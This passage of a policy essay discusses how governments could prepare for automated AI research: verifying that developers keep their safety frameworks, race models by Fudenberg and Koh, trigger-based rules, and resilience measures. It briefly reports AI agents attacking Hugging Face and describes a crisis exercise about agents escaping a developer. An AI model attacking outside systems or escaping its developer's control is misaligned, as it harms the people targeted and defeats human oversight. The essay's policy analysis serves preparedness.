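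California and New York let companies write their own safety frameworks. Ball sees this partly as a strength, because nobody knows what the best safeguards are. The weakness is that nobody checks whether companies follow their frameworks, which he compares to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's law. OpenAI's safety policy was ambiguous, and people argued about it online because there was no trusted institution to resolve the ambiguities.

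Ball proposes private bodies of experts, overseen by federal agencies, to check whether companies keep their promises. These bodies would also help the industry develop technical standards and advise the government on how automated research could affect jobs, competition and national security. They could begin without a new law if, for example, insurers agreed to cover only developers that passed verification. Such a system can be cheap. Financial audits, for example, cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average, by Ball's figures.

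Ball acknowledges that verification might cost too much for new companies, become a box-ticking exercise, or fall under the industry's influence. He also says the verifiers might join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. Ball has some personal interest in the subject. He discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since announced a move to OpenAI to build a policy team.

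AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers hire their own overseers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. This would work better for moderate accidents than for catastrophes. An insurer with $2 billion of capital can't lose more than that, whether an accident causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Insurers also have no data from past intelligence explosions with which to calculate a premium.

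Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) doubts that licensed verifiers would be independent. It also argues that treating AI as a single thing lets any risk justify sweeping oversight. That is a good reason to restrict verifiers to specific claims, such as the claim that a monitor checks every action research agents take.

Timing is a bigger problem for Ball. He expected independent verification to become practical over the following year or two, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive." Leicht, in *send them in*, would also like to keep responding to problems as they arise, but points out that this requires time between surprises, and thinks the government is running out of that time. Like Ball, he proposes third-party oversight, but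 he wants it sooner.

### Does disclosure calm a race or feed it?

Most proposals for early action begin with disclosure. But a company that learns what its rival is doing might relax or hurry to catch up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines these reactions with a mathematical model. Clark recommends the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*.

In the model, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's technology improves. The further the leading firm advances its technology, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, they keep earning and no new risk arises.

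A firm wants to continue while further progress raises its profits at a faster rate than the rate at which disaster might strike. In one example, the first rate is v + s/2 when the firms are level. Here v is the value of better technology in itself, and s is how strongly profits depend on being ahead. The risk starts at h and grows exponentially at rate m. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues beyond the time

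t = (1/m) × ln((v + s/2) / h)

With v = 0.3, h = 0.2 and m = 0.4, the limit is about 1.0 if being ahead doesn't matter (s = 0). If s is 1, the limit is about 3.5, and the firms may continue until the risk is four times its starting level. Perfect transparency limits the race because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, but even then the race isn't safe.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because the firm that stops first falls behind and still faces the risk its rival creates. Faster news solves this, but each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

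Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that neither firm is sure the other would ever stop.

| How much the firms trust each other | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| Little | Both race until disaster |
| Moderately | Either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| A great deal | Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever |

At moderate trust, a little more transparency can make things worse. Suppose it takes a year to learn that a rival has stopped. Waiting for proof then means another year of danger, so a firm may prefer to stop at once and hope. If the news takes three months, waiting is cheaper, and each firm may wait for the other. If it takes a day, stopping first is nearly safe again. (These periods only illustrate the argument; the model doesn't give them.)

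In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find that cooperation is harder when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed and two firms have agreed to keep to that pace. A firm that secretly works at top speed for six months gains a lead of three months' progress at that speed. If its rival finds out after one month, the lead is only two weeks.

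Both models suggest that companies need to learn quickly whether a rival has slowed down, but don't need to learn how its AI systems work. Confidential quarterly reports to a government are too slow for this, and rivals never see them. An embedded auditor could confirm within days that a company had stopped a training run, without revealing the company's methods to rivals. But the models leave out a great deal. They include only two firms, which agree about how dangerous the technology is, and nobody knows how much real companies trust each other.

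### What waiting could cost

Governments that don't act now may adopt worse policies later. IFP expects that if serious risks appear, the public and politicians will demand action, which could lead to hasty or draconian measures such as a ban on new data centres. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter propose a middle course in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They think precautionary rules could stifle useful innovation or drive it to countries with less oversight, and that regulators have little idea what to regulate while the risks are uncertain. Bullock (2026) recommends that governments avoid over-regulating for now and build the capacity to regulate competently later. Bullock and Winter support spending heavily on this because they consider the cost small compared with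 what is at stake.

Such preparation carries political risk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, supports the plan but questions its claim that these powers don't lend themselves to abuse. He notes that a determined government can usually find a more forceful way to use a power than its drafters imagined. Because of this danger, Bullock and Winter oppose a massive expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry.

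### Five tests for early measures

IFP proposes five criteria for choosing which measures to adopt now. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be safe. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

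The table applies these tests to four measures. The verdicts are rough judgements, not IFP's own.

| Test | Reporting | Embedded auditors | Licensing | A cap on research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only severe harm | Yes, if it covers only automated research | Mostly, though they would see other work | Only if few models need a licence | Only if it covers dangerous research |
| Doesn't slow the spread of existing AI | Passes | Passes | Only if existing models are exempt | Passes, and might speed it up |
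| Cheap or useful anyway | Passes | Probably, since they could also find weak security | Doubtful | Fails if it applies now |
| Doesn't punish caution | Passes if every company must report | Passes if every company has them | Passes at home, but foreign rivals may gain | Passes at home, but foreign rivals may gain |
| Hard to misuse | Mostly | Depends on who appoints them | Fails if officials have wide discretion | Fails if officials can choose whom to slow |

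Reporting does best, and embedded auditors do nearly as well. Licensing could be justified if the danger were clear, but it would give officials a great deal of power before they had a reliable test to apply. It is also unlikely to be adopted in Washington for now. The order Trump signed in June rules out mandatory licensing, and the Hoover Institution reports that he had earlier withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

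None of IFP's five criteria requires a measure to work. A form that companies filled in and nobody read could pass them all. The criteria are good at screening out measures that governments would regret adopting, but they can't show which measures it would be a mistake to omit.

### Rules that can change

A cap on research speed looks much better if it takes effect only after a trigger. Chan and colleagues recommend this general approach, in which governments prepare in advance and activate measures as evidence emerges.

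A stricter trigger gives fewer false alarms but misses more real accelerations. Suppose each of two indicators gives a false alarm 10% of the time and catches 80% of real accelerations. If their errors are independent, requiring both before a cap takes effect would cut false alarms to 1% but catch only 64% of accelerations. A law could use one indicator to trigger extra reporting, which is a small burden, and require both for a cap.

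An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but they often renew it. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions had expiry dates, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A three-year reporting law could also lapse while AI research was accelerating, just when the government needed the information. Reporting rules should therefore last longer than emergency powers, which should lapse quickly unless a court or legislature extends them.

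Review clauses let governments correct a bad measure without starting again. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The Commission can make changes faster because California's legislature still has to act on the department's advice. But faster changes can reduce democratic input. Clark notes that a flexible system might let agencies skip public comment on some rules, so small companies would lose a chance to explain how a rule would hurt them.

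A narrow rule would do less damage if it turned out to be a mistake. It could cover only agents that can change training code or start large training runs at the biggest developers. University researchers and businesses that use chatbots would not be affected. But a company could avoid the rule by splitting a large run into smaller ones, so the rule would also need a review clause.

### Measures worth having anyway

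Some preparations would be useful even if AI research never accelerated. Some of these would build what IFP calls "resilience", the ability to withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. Stronger defences would let society cope with more capable systems, so governments would have less need to slow research. But they would help only if they were ready in time, and some take much longer to build than others.

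**Cyber defences.** IFP describes a three-year project that would give critical infrastructure defenders free computing power and AI tools to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Another project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors. Both would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws.

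The work has to start with the most important systems. IFP estimates that AI hacking abilities double about every five months, or about seven times during a three-year project. It also expected Chinese organisations to have a model comparable to Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which is only weeks away. If progress accelerated, AI could also speed up much of the repair work, but hospitals and power companies would still have to install the fixes.

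**Biological defences.** IFP wants companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. It proposes spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would read the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics to detect previously unknown viruses. It also recommends stockpiles of respirators, factories that can quickly start making medicines, and trials of ways to clean indoor air.

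Pandemics also occur naturally, so this money would be well spent even if AI didn't add to the risk. IFP admits that as of mid-2025, researchers had measured no significant effect of AI on novices' ability to make biological weapons. Screening could begin fairly soon, and a stockpile is useful as soon as it is full. Factories and trials take years, and AI can't shorten them much, so they would probably come too late if governments waited for an acceleration before starting them.

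**Protection of model weights.** A thief who copied a model's weights could run the developer's best research agents without their safeguards. IFP wants the military, intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Better protection also helps cautious companies, because a company's lead gives it time for safety work only if nobody can steal the weights.

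Companies could restrict access and watch for large transfers of data within months, but they would need far longer to keep out a determined state. They would have to do both before any theft, since nobody can take back a stolen copy. Tighter security also slows everyday research, even if no one ever attempts a theft.

**Emergency plans.** The guidelines that IFP wants CAISI to write would also serve as a plan for the "day after" an explosive jump in capabilities. They would cover which lines of research are less risky and how to divide computing power between safety and new capabilities. Nobody would have to follow the plan exactly. A small team could write a first version in months, so a plan could be ready even if progress sped up soon. But it would need regular updates, and it wouldn't help if the people named in it had no legal power to act.

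Officials and companies could run crisis exercises to rehearse an incident, such as AI agents escaping from a developer on a Saturday night. They would quickly learn whether the developer knew whom to call and whether that person could act. An exercise takes a few months to prepare and days to run, so there is probably time for several.

Fixing the problems an exercise reveals is harder. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. It revealed confusion about who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. When Covid-19 arrived a few months later, the government had the same problems.

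**AI skills in government.** The other preparations all depend on officials who understand the technology. Even private verification does, as Bullock and Winter point out, because someone in government has to know whether the verifiers are any good. These officials could also help buy software, investigate fraud and protect government networks.

But recruitment is slow. If CAISI began hiring on the day of full automation in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example and took a year to fill its posts, AI progress would by then be 2.7 times as fast as when hiring began. The new staff would still have to learn the job. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies hire private AI specialists on contract, which could be quicker if the agencies arranged the contracts and security clearances beforehand.
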